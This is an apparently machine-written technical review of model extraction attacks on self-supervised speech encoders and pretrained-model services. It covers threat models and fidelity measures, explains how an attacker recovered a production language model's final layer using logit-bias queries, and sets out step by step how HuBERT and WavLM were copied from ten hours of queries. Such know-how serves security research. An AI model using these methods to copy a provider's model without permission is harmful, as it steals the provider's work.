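# Model extraction attacks on self-supervised speech models and on pretrained models offered as services

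## Self-supervised speech models and what it means to copy one

In a model extraction attack, someone trains a copy of a machine-learning model on the model's answers to queries, without the owner's permission. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's files. A customer of the service that runs the model can send it inputs, keep the outputs, and train another model to produce the same outputs. Researchers demonstrated this on commercial prediction services in 2016 and have since done it to image classifiers, language models and image encoders.

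The best-known self-supervised speech models include wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. These models convert a recording into long lists of numbers, which are a good starting point for many tasks, such as transcription, telling speakers apart and recognising spoken commands. Training one takes a great deal of audio and computing, which gives a company a reason to keep the model private and sell access to it. Anyone can download HuBERT and WavLM, so researchers who copy them do so only as a stand-in for copying private models.

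### Learning from audio without transcripts

Speech recognisers traditionally learned from recordings paired with transcripts. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) write in *wav2vec 2.0* that this takes thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which most of the world's nearly 7,000 languages do not have. Self-supervised learning avoids the problem by training a model to predict hidden or altered parts of unlabelled data. The result is an encoder, a model that turns an input such as a speech clip into representations (or embeddings), which are lists of numbers for the whole clip or for short slices of it. Someone can then train a small model on the representations, or adjust the whole encoder, to do a specific job, called a "downstream task", with far less labelled data than before. After training on 53,000 hours of audio without transcripts, wav2vec 2.0 needed only ten minutes of transcribed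 speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8 per cent on clean audiobook recordings, when used with a separate language model.

A text model can learn by predicting hidden words. Speech has no ready-made list of units to predict, and nothing in a recording marks where one sound stops and the next begins. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) got around this by creating the units first. They took 960 hours of audiobook recordings and described each short frame of sound by 39 numbers that summarise its spectrum. They then sorted the frames into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around shared centres. Each frame's cluster number served as a rough label for the kind of sound it contained.

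The network itself starts from the raw waveform. Seven convolutional layers (filters that slide along the signal) reduce the waveform to one vector every 20 milliseconds. The training procedure picks 8 per cent of these frames at random and, from each, blanks out a run of ten frames, which hides somewhat more than half of the recording once the runs overlap. A transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, reads what remains and assigns a probability to each cluster for each hidden frame. Training lowers the loss

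L = − Σ log p(zₜ | X̃, t), summed over the hidden frames t,

where zₜ is the cluster number of frame t and X̃ is the recording with its gaps.

The loss counts only the masked frames. If it counted only the visible ones, the network would merely learn to imitate the clustering algorithm. To predict the masked frames, it has to infer which sounds plausibly come between the visible ones, which requires some knowledge of words. The clusters need not be very good for this to work. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues attribute HuBERT's success mainly to the consistency of the cluster numbers. They then ran a second round of training with better clusters, made by sorting the sixth-layer output of the first network into 500 groups. At the speed they report, the two rounds took about 62 hours on 32 graphics processors for the Base model, the smallest of three. The larger two used 60,000 hours of audio and 128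 or 256 processors.

The other two models use variations of this task. wav2vec 2.0 learns its own set of sound units during training, and for each hidden frame the network must pick the correct unit from a set that includes 100 wrong ones from the same recording. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second voice into a fifth of the training clips, so the network must identify what the main speaker said. The Base+ and Large versions also train on 94,000 hours of more varied audio.

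### What comes out, and where in the network it sits

HuBERT Base and WavLM Base both have 12 transformer layers, and each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers about every 20 milliseconds. One second of speech therefore yields about 460,000 numbers, nearly thirty times the number of samples in the input audio. The Large versions have 24 layers of 1,024 numbers.

Different layers are useful for different tasks. Chen and colleagues examined how much weight downstream models put on each layer. In the Base models, tasks that concern who is speaking relied on the bottom layers, while speech recognition and intent classification relied on the top ones. In the Large models, the middle layers mattered most for speaker tasks. Lower layers help identify speakers partly because they are close to the waveform and still carry the acoustic detail that makes a voice recognisable.

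The information in the upper layers depends on the training task. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) measured how closely each layer of eleven models correlates with labels for phones (individual speech sounds) and words. The network in wav2vec 2.0 is trained to recover features from near its own input, and its phone and word content peaks in the intermediate layers and falls towards the top. An earlier study, *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021), located the phonetic peak of the Base version at around layers 6 and 7. HuBERT and WavLM are trained to predict clusters derived from the middle layers of a network, and their phone and word content is concentrated in higher layers. First-round HuBERT, whose clusters come from plain acoustic features, had its phonetic peak in a lower layer,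 which suggests that the source of the training targets matters more than the form of the prediction task.

Emotion is harder to assign to particular layers. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review of the field, lists sentiment among the things that representations may encode, along with speaker, language and recording channel. Mood affects word choice as well as pitch and pace, so an emotion recogniser plausibly needs information from both early and late layers.

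A downstream model can sort this out for itself, and the standard benchmark lets it. In *SUPERB*, by Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), the encoder stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change. A small task model receives a weighted sum of the encoder's layers,

hₜ = w₁hₜ⁽¹⁾ + w₂hₜ⁽²⁾ + … ,

and learns the weights w along with its own parameters. For keyword spotting the task model is tiny: it averages the vectors over the clip and applies a single linear layer. The original benchmark had ten tasks covering content, speaker, meaning and emotion, and later additions brought it to fifteen.

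Chen and colleagues report that HuBERT Base reaches 96.3 per cent accuracy for keyword spotting, 98.3 for intent and 64.9 for emotion (four classes). When conventional spectral features replace the encoder's output, the scores are 8.6, 9.1 and 35.4. These gaps overstate the encoder's advantage a little, because engineers normally pair spectral features with a much bigger network. They still show how much of the work the encoder has done before a customer receives its output.

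*Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) calls SUPERB the most widely used benchmark for speech foundation models, and *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025) still lists it as the general test for frozen ones. SUPERB is also convenient for judging a stolen copy of a model, because an evaluator can replace the original with the copy, train the same small models on top, and compare the scores.

### What counts as extraction

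Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, and later work has largely kept their definition. An adversary with black-box access to a target model f sees only its inputs and outputs, and tries to learn a model f̂, called the surrogate, that closely approximates f.

The method is close to distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers often distil their own models to make them smaller, and DistilHuBERT is a student of this kind. *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses DistilHuBERT's loss function to try to copy HuBERT and WavLM as an attacker would. The training calculations are the same in both cases, but an attacker lacks permission and has only an outsider's limited access to the teacher.

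Someone who breaks into a server and takes the weight files has the model itself, so *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats this as direct theft and reserves "extraction" for copying through queries. A surrogate may differ from the target in design and size, and even one that behaves identically need not have the same weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that, in a common type of network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so no set of queries can tell the two versions apart.

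It is less settled whether "model extraction" includes the extraction of training data, where an attacker gets a model to reproduce memorised examples, such as someone's email address. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) include it in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. It is better treated separately, because recovering training data exposes the people in the data, whereas copying a model's function harms the provider.

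### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be judged by its task accuracy, which is how often it is correct, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Suppose the target is a keyword spotter that gets 90 of 100 clips right. Copy A repeats all ten of the target's mistakes and adds four new ones, so its accuracy is 86% and its fidelity is 96%. Copy B also fails on four clips that the target got right, but it correctly names eight of the ten that the target got wrong and repeats the other two mistakes, so its accuracy is 94% and its fidelity is 88%.

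| Model | Correct, out of 100 | Same answer as the target, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90 | 100 |
| Copy A | 86 | 96 |
| Copy B | 94 | 88 |

Whether a copier wants Copy A, the better replica, or Copy B, the better product, depends on the motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, which aims to obtain a working model without paying for its development, from reconnaissance, which aims to study the copy in private and prepare an attack on the original. Copy B is enough for a thief, but an attacker looking for audio that fools the target wants Copy A, because its weak spots should also be the target's.

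The two measures can differ by no more than the target's own error rate, since they give the same result on every clip the target gets right. The distinction hardly matters for keyword spotting with HuBERT, which is 96 per cent accurate. It could matter much more for emotion recognition, where the same encoder leads to a wrong answer on more than a third of clips.

The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, in which the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input. A copier who trains on examples is unlikely to achieve this. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copier had the target's entire training set and training settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4 per cent fidelity.

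A copied encoder is harder to evaluate because it outputs vectors, which can't be marked right or wrong. The usual solution is to attach a small classifier to the target and another to the copy, then compare the two classifiers. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) did this for image encoders in *Can't Steal?* and found that accuracy and agreement rose and fell together.

### What the copier can send, see and know

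A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do and know, and extraction results mean little without one. In Hsu, Li and colleagues' threat model for speech, the attacker can send audio clips of their choosing and receive representations from the service, but knows neither the target's architecture nor its training corpus. The attacker is limited by a query budget, measured as the total length of audio sent.

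The first item assumes that the copier has recordings to send, but not that the recordings have transcripts. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, distinguish three cases for images that also apply to speech. The copier's data may be part of the target's training set, different data of the same kind, or data of another kind. The last case is the realistic one when a provider trains on private data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also describes "data-free" extraction, in which the copier starts with no data, synthesises queries and refines them based on the target's outputs.

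Not knowing the target's architecture is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Liu and colleagues advise the copier to choose a powerful architecture for the surrogate. The copier also does not need to know how the target was trained, because the surrogate learns from the target's outputs and does not repeat the original training exercise with clusters and gaps.

The assumption about what the service returns is more doubtful, and it favours the copier. Hsu, Li and colleagues assume that the service returns a separate representation from each transformer layer, because a weighted sum of layers serves downstream tasks better than the last layer alone. However, Pasad and colleagues found that one well-chosen intermediate layer often matches the weighted sum, and for speech recognition beat it by 4 to 9 per cent in three of the models they tried. A provider could therefore return a single layer,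 and many customers would lose little. But the best layer varies from task to task, so a provider with a broad clientele has some reason to offer several.

Attack budgets vary across the literature, so success rates alone are hard to compare. Most papers measure the budget in queries, which works for images but not for speech, where a clip can last two seconds or fifteen. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds computing power and time to the list of constraints. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* calls the query budget "inseparable" from the reported fidelity, which seems right, because a copy that reaches 90 per cent agreement after ten hours of audio is a much bigger problem for a provider than one that needs ten thousand hours.

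### Services that return labels and services that return representations

Most early work on model extraction studied services that return a final prediction. For example, a customer sends an audio clip to a keyword spotter and gets back "yes", "stop" or "unknown", perhaps with a confidence score. SUPERB's version of this task has twelve possible answers. An attacker who copies such a service gets a model that can only spot keywords.

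An embedding service returns representations instead of labels, and customers train their own classifiers on them. For a one-second clip, it could return anything from a single vector to the 460,000 numbers that all the layers of a Base model produce. A copier therefore has to train the surrogate to produce vectors close to the target's, and Liu and colleagues found that methods built for classifiers do this less well than a method designed for encoders. The copier can then use the surrogate for every downstream task that the original serves, including tasks they had not thought of when they copied it, and can even sell it as a rival embedding service.

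Research on model extraction moved from prediction services to encoders in about six years. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues attacked simple models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services. For logistic regression with d input features, the confidence scores from d + 1 queries give enough equations to solve for every parameter. They copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a BigML decision tree with 4,013 queries. When they used only labels without confidence scores, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. By 2019, Jagielski and colleagues were training copies of an image classifier that had learned from a billion proprietary images, and had classified extraction attacks by whether they aim for accuracy or fidelity. StolenEncoder and *Can't Steal?* both appeared in January 2022, and each presents itself as the first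 work of its kind on image encoders. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues also attacked image encoders that year, in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, and argued that encoders are especially easy to copy because their outputs are so large. Hsu, Li and colleagues extended the attack to speech models, also in 2022. Companies were already selling text embeddings, and Hsu, Li and colleagues predicted that they would one day sell speech representations in the same way.

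## Why a representation gives away more than a label

Dziedzic and colleagues argued that encoders are easier to copy because their outputs are so large. A service that returns three layers of HuBERT Base, each with 50 vectors a second and 768 numbers per vector, gives out 3 × 50 × 768 = 115,200 numbers per second of audio. A keyword spotter with 12 possible answers returns at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits per clip, and only if all 12 answers are equally likely. In practice the copier learns less, because the surrogate soon guesses most answers correctly. If the surrogate rightly puts 90 per cent probability on one answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other eleven, the target's label adds about 0.8 bits.

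The raw count exaggerates the difference, though. A number helps the copier only if it can't be predicted from the other numbers, and speech representations repeat information from one frame to the next and across the 768 dimensions.

In *On Compressing Sequences for Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured the first kind of repetition on DistilHuBERT. Averaging each pair of neighbouring frames, which halves the rate to 25 vectors a second, slightly lowered the error rate in phone recognition, from 16.3 to 15.6 per cent. Averaging four frames at a time raised it to 30.1 per cent. But joining four vectors end to end, which discards nothing, raised it just as much, so the increase came from the recogniser, which cannot output more labels than it has frames. When they used the true boundaries between phones to decide which frames to merge, about ten vectors a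 second were enough.

For the second kind, Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, trained nine versions of first-round HuBERT and computed the effective rank of their layers. Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Singular values measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. The effective rank would be 768 if the vectors spread equally in all directions and 1 if they all lay on a line. For layer nine, it was 441 in one version and 608 in another. These figures are for vectors summed over whole utterances, so those for single frames may differ.

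Ten vectors a second, each with 441 independent numbers, make 4,410 numbers a second. Even if the three layers were duplicates and each number carried only one usable bit, the vectors would still carry over a thousand times as much information as the label.

Returning more numbers helps a copier only if they contain information about the model. A service that returned the customer's own waveform would send back 16,000 numbers a second, but a copier could learn nothing about the model from them.

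### What the extra numbers teach a copier

A copier who receives a label learns which side of a boundary the input falls on. A copier who receives a representation has a correct value for every coordinate to use as a regression target, and can measure the size and direction of the surrogate's error at each training step. Suppose a toy encoder multiplies an input of d numbers by an unknown matrix B. If the service returns the full output, d linearly independent queries determine every entry of B. If it returns only the sign of one output number, each answer narrows down one row of B, and the other rows stay unknown. Real encoders are not linear, and no such count of queries exists for them.

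The closest recent theory is for classifiers with two possible answers. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses how many queries a copier needs to make a copy that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With labels alone, the worst case is on the order of d/ε, where d here is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. If the answers also reveal when an input is near the boundary, the number falls to the order of d log(1/ε). For d = 10 and an error of 1 per cent, that is 1,000 queries against about 46, ignoring constants. A fraud filter could leak this information by accident if it replied "review needed" only to borderline transactions. In tests on seven tasks, the copier received the nearest input on the other side of the boundary along with each label, and needed up to 200 times fewer queries than a published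 label-only attack.

The advantage can also disappear, as it does for linear classifiers on well-behaved data, such as data with a bell-shaped distribution. Gaikwad's two rates match in this case because a copier who chooses queries carefully can narrow down the boundary from labels alone. An encoder has no boundary, so the result applies to encoders only by analogy. Still, the result makes it plausible that richer answers change how fast the number of queries needed grows as the copier demands more precision.

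### Correct up to a linear transformation

The copier doesn't have to reproduce the target's vectors exactly. Suppose the surrogate outputs f̂(x) = A f(x), where f(x) is the target's representation and A is any invertible matrix. A linear classifier C on the target's output then has an exact counterpart on the copy's:

C f(x) = (C A⁻¹) f̂(x).

Anyone who trains a new classifier on the copy can find this counterpart, given enough labelled examples, though it would be harder to find if A nearly flattened some directions. Distillation already uses this freedom. The DistilHuBERT loss, as Meng and colleagues write it, multiplies the student's vector v by a learned matrix W before comparing it with the teacher's vector, using a separate W for each of the teacher's layers 4, 8 and 12. If all three matched perfectly, any weighted sum of those layers would be a linear function of v. A perfect match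 is unlikely, since v has 768 numbers and the three targets have 2,304 in total.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a broad family of models a linear transformation is the only thing that can differ. In this family, the probability of answer y for input x is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is a representation of M numbers, g(y) is a vector for each possible answer, and the sum runs over all answers y′. Suppose a target and a copy assign the same probabilities to every input. Take two answers, a and b, and the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The denominators cancel, which leaves

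(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (ĝ(a) − ĝ(b)) · f̂(x).

Collect M such pairs and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, L and L̂. Then Lᵀ f(x) = L̂ᵀ f̂(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

f̂(x) = (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x).

Because the matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input, a copier who matches the target's full probabilities over enough answers obtains its representation, up to a linear transformation, without seeing it. This weakens the contrast between classifiers and encoders, since a service that returns detailed scores may give away nearly as much as one that returns representations, and only bare labels are clearly safer.

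The theorem assumes that the two models agree exactly, which in practice requires unlimited data and perfect training, and that there are at least M + 1 possible answers. Scores for 12 keywords give only 11 equations for 768 unknowns. HuBERT's own training task also has too few possible answers, with 100 or 500 clusters. According to *k2SSL* (2024), that task also compares the clusters with a projection of the network's output, so the theorem does not cover the 768 numbers a customer would receive.

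It also does not cover intermediate layers, which many speech tasks depend on. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found that the last layers were much closer to linear transformations of each other than the earlier layers were. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a copy of HuBERT is good enough for downstream tasks.

Separately trained encoders seem to arrive at similar geometry, at least for text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained translators between the vector spaces of different text encoders without using any text that both encoders had processed. Each translator learned from a million embeddings per encoder. For every pairing of five text encoders, the translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates at least 82 per cent of the time. On medical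 records, which were unlike the training texts, the success rate ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the pairing.

A copier could attach such a translator to a public encoder to imitate a private one on new texts. But the combination would contain no information that the public encoder does not already capture, so it is a poor way to steal whatever makes the private encoder better.

### Reading a layer off the output scores

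Researchers have used this kind of algebra on a commercial service. A language model turns a prompt p into a hidden state g(p) of h numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The smallest LLaMA model, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

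Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited this mismatch. Imagine a model with one hidden number and three tokens. Every list of scores is then a multiple of the same three numbers, and a single query reveals their proportions. In general, the scores for n prompts form the columns of a matrix

Q = W H,

where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, which is its number of independent columns, cannot exceed h. The copier therefore sends prompts until each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is h. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then writes Q as U Σ Vᵀ, and

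U Σ = W G

for some unknown h × h matrix G. The copier has the final projection layer, up to a linear transformation. It follows that the copier can also work out G⁻¹ g(p), a linear transformation of the hidden state, for any prompt whose full scores they have collected. In that sense a service that exposes full scores is an embedding service too.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, measured each against a fixed reference token, subtracted the bias, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the hidden size, which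 OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. Their raw count for gpt-3.5-turbo's embedding size was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed 4,096 because embedding sizes are usually powers of two.

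This recovers only one layer, not the network that computes g(p). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers, because the rest of the model is non-linear. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still considered it impractical to recover all the parameters of billion-parameter models. Someone who wants the rest of the model's abilities has to train a surrogate on examples.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other mitigations, that providers stop customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query, since the combination makes the attack ten times cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues note that an attacker can still recover scores from the bias alone, only more slowly, and that OpenAI seemed to be relying on this slowness. They also show that an attacker who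 has extracted the layer can work faster, because about h scores then determine all the others for a new prompt. Removing the bias option would stop the known attacks, but customers use it to block unwanted words.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies in theory whether a whole language model can be copied from its scores. It considers a table with a row for each possible opening of a text, a column for each possible continuation, and the model's scores as entries. If the table has low rank, a copier who can request scores for any sequence can learn a close approximation of the model in a manageable (polynomial) number of queries. With only sampled text, the copier may face a problem widely believed to be intractable.

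In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the result to tables that, like those of real models, have only approximately low rank. The guarantee does not yet cover real models, because the proof requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank. In the model they measured, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank.

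### The same encoder, copied from labels and from representations

Dziedzic and colleagues directly compared copying an encoder from its representations with copying it from labels. Their target was an image encoder trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset using SimCLR, a self-supervised method. They trained one copy on the encoder's representations, which have 512 numbers each. For the other, they added a final layer to the target that sorted images into CIFAR10's ten classes, and trained the copy on the resulting labels. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder for three tasks: CIFAR10, the similar photographs of STL10, and the house numbers of SVHN.

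| Accuracy, per cent | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Copy trained on representations | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Copy trained on labels | 66.9 | 56.0 | 38.1 |

The gap is 8.6 points on each of the photograph tasks and 31.5 points on house numbers (SVHN). This pattern fits the theory better than the CIFAR10 result alone does. Labels for animals and vehicles provide little training signal about the shapes of digits, whereas the representation contains features that aren't needed to predict the ten labels. The first copy even beats the target on SVHN, so downstream accuracy is a loose measure of how closely a copy resembles the original.

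These results come from one small image model, and the CIFAR10 column may overstate the copies' accuracy. The representation figures match those from a run whose 9,000 queries came from the CIFAR10 test set, which was also used to measure accuracy. The other two columns do not have this problem.

There is also no guarantee of how well a copy will do on inputs unlike the copier's queries. *MISLEADER* (2025) bounds the difference between a copy's error on its queries and its error on new inputs, but only for new inputs from the same source as the queries. The bound shrinks as 1/√n for n queries, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

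*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) uses the distance between the target's and the copy's representations to limit how their classifications can differ. Suppose each model picks the class whose description, encoded as a vector of length one, best matches its representation of the input. If the two representations are within a distance δ of each other, the copy can score a different class above the target's choice by at most 2δ, so the models disagree only on near-ties. However, the proof that the representations are close assumes that every new input has a near neighbour among the inputs used to train the copy. When Dziedzic and colleagues queried the CIFAR10 encoder with house numbers instead of photographs, the copy reached only 71.8 per cent on CIFAR10, even after 50,000 queries.

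## The experiment that copied HuBERT and WavLM

Only one published experiment has copied a large self-supervised speech model by querying it. In 2022 Hsu, Li and colleagues treated HuBERT and WavLM as if they were private, sent them between six minutes and ten hours of audio, and trained a much smaller encoder on the outputs. With ten hours of audio, the copy of WavLM Base+ closed more than half the performance gap between the target and a small model built without querying it in keyword spotting, intent classification and emotion recognition. In speaker diarisation (working out who speaks when), it closed 14 per cent of the gap.

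Nobody seems to have repeated or extended the experiment. In their systematic survey of extraction attacks from August 2025, Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by data type into those on text, vision and graph models, with no category for speech. In later papers that train small copies of speech encoders, the goal is compression and the researchers have full access to the original.

The attack was the first on a large speech encoder, though not the first on an audio model. A few months earlier, Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification*, copied a small convolutional network that identifies the speaker of a clip. Their target was trained on LibriSpeech, a public corpus of audiobook recordings, and their queries came from VoxCeleb, a corpus of celebrity interviews. Sending all 138,361 VoxCeleb clips gave a copy that was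 right 64.8 per cent of the time. Training a generator on VoxCeleb and sending three million synthetic clips raised accuracy to 84.4 per cent. That is a lot of queries for a model that can only recognise the target's own list of speakers, and the attack also assumed that the copier knew the target's exact architecture and training settings. Hsu, Li and colleagues assumed no such knowledge and used far less audio to copy a model that serves many tasks.

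### Pretraining before the first query

Ten hours of answers is very little for training an encoder from random weights. HuBERT Base needed 960 hours of audio, all of LibriSpeech. Hsu, Li and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. In stage one, the copier uses self-supervised learning to train a small encoder with two transformer layers on unlabelled LibriSpeech audio, without querying the target. In stage two, the copier selects a small part of the corpus, sends those clips to the target, and stores the representations it returns from layers 4, 8 and 12. The copier then trains the encoder further to make its outputs resemble those representations.

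The split makes sense because anyone can download unlabelled audio such as LibriSpeech for free, whereas a provider charges for queries and may count them. The copier has to send each clip only once, however many times the surrogate trains on it. At 115,200 numbers per second of audio, the answers for ten hours of audio come to about 4.1 billion numbers, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Stage one also gives the experiment a proper baseline. A surrogate trained only to that point shows how well the copier could do without the target, so any improvement in stage two comes from the target. A weaker baseline would make almost any copy look excellent. For example, conventional spectral features score 8.6 per cent on SUPERB's keyword task. Measured from there, a small model that scores 96.0 per cent has closed 99.6 per cent of the gap to HuBERT's 96.3, even though hardly any of that gain would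 require knowledge that only HuBERT could supply.

### The loss

Stage two uses the loss that Chang, Yang and Lee (2021), in *DistilHuBERT*, had designed to shrink HuBERT to a quarter of its size. For one layer l of the target it is

L⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₜ [ (1/D) ‖hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ − ĥₜ⁽ˡ⁾‖₁ − λ log σ(cos(hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, ĥₜ⁽ˡ⁾)) ],

and the total is L⁽⁴⁾ + L⁽⁸⁾ + L⁽¹²⁾. Here hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the target's vector for frame t, ĥₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the surrogate's prediction of it, and D is the length of the vector, 768 for the Base models. The sum runs over all frames of the clip.

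The first term is the L1 distance, which is the absolute difference in each coordinate, averaged over the 768 coordinates. The second term depends only on direction, through the cosine, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the cosine to a positive number so that it has a logarithm, and λ sets the weight of the cosine term. Chang and colleagues used λ = 1, so this term ranges from 1.31 for opposite vectors to 0.31 for aligned ones, and even a perfect copy has a loss above zero.

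The two terms penalise different mistakes. If the target's vector is (1, 2) and the surrogate predicts (2, 4), the direction is right and the cosine term is at its minimum, but the average difference is 1.5. A prediction of (2, 1) has a smaller average difference, 1.0, but a worse direction, with a cosine of 0.8 and a cosine term of 0.37. The cosine term helps a little. When Chang and colleagues dropped it, intent accuracy fell from 95.0 to 93.4 per cent and the word error rate in speech recognition rose from 13.3 to 13.7 per cent.

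After training, Chang and colleagues discard the three output heads that predicted the layers and keep the shared vector that fed them, which had to hold enough information for all three predictions.

A real service might return only one layer, and Chang and colleagues happen to have tested what a student learns from that.

| Layers of HuBERT the student learned to predict | Intent, accuracy (%) | Speaker identification, accuracy (%) | Speech recognition, word error rate (%) |
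|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 and 12 | 94.99 | 73.54 | 13.34 |
| 4 only | 79.09 | 76.85 | 14.90 |
| 8 only | 96.89 | 61.52 | 12.28 |
| 12 only | 95.52 | 65.14 | 13.48 |

A student trained on layer 8 alone does better than the three-layer student on intent classification and transcription, but scores 12 points lower on speaker identification. So if a provider returned only one layer, the copy would do fewer tasks well, but it would still be good at whatever that layer does best, which is presumably why the provider chose to sell that layer.

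### Which clips to send

An attacker with a fixed budget has to choose which few hours of a large corpus to use. Hsu, Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them.

One way to choose clips is by the surrogate's own pretraining loss. After stage one, the copier can compute this loss for every clip in the corpus without sending any queries. A high loss means that the surrogate predicts the hidden parts of the clip badly, so the copier sends the clips with the highest loss, expecting the surrogate to learn most from the target's answers to them. However, some clips may be hard to predict because the recording is poor, and the target's answers to those may not teach the surrogate much.

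Another method looks for variety in what the clips contain. It represents each clip as a sequence of discrete tokens, where a token stands for a kind of sound, and collects every run of three tokens (a trigram). The Jaccard distance between two clips with trigram sets A and B is

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 if the sets are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose clip A has the tokens 4 8 1 6 and clip B has 4 8 1 3. The trigrams of A are 481 and 816, and those of B are 481 and 813. They share one trigram out of three distinct ones, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A third clip, C, with tokens 7 2 9 5, shares nothing with either and is at distance 1 from both.

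Farthest-point sampling uses these distances to choose the queries. At each step, the copier adds the clip that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Starting from A, the copier would add C before B, since B mostly repeats A.

Real clips may be harder to tell apart this way. With 100 kinds of token, there are a million possible trigrams, but a twelve-second clip with 50 tokens a second has at most 598. Many pairs of unrelated clips will then have distances close to 1, so the method will have little basis for choosing between them.

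Of two other methods, one used transcripts to judge content and the other picked clips to include as many speakers as possible. LibriSpeech comes with transcripts and speaker labels, but an attacker with only raw recordings would have neither. These methods are therefore more useful for checking what kind of variety matters than as practical attacks.

The older attack provides some evidence on the effect of speaker variety. Afonja and colleagues took two sets of 19,160 clips from the target's own training data. The copy reached 80.1 per cent accuracy when the set covered all the speakers and 37.6 per cent when it covered only 200 of them. But their target output a probability for each named speaker, so leaving out a speaker left the copier with almost no examples of one possible answer. An encoder has no such list of speakers, so the effect is probably weaker.

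### What ten hours bought

Hsu, Li and colleagues tried budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10 hours and judged the surrogates on four SUPERB tasks. A convenient way to express the results is the share of the gap that the queries closed:

(score of copy − score of unqueried surrogate) / (score of target − score of unqueried surrogate).

Diarisation is scored by error rate, so both differences are negative, but the formula works the same way. The shares below are for loss-based selection with ten hours of queries and WavLM Base+ as the target.

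| Task | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Intent classification | 68 |
| Keyword spotting | 61 |
| Emotion recognition | 55 |
| Speaker diarisation | 14 |

The first three figures are impressive for a budget of about 1 per cent of LibriSpeech, which is a far smaller fraction of the 94,000 hours used to train WavLM Base+. They measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

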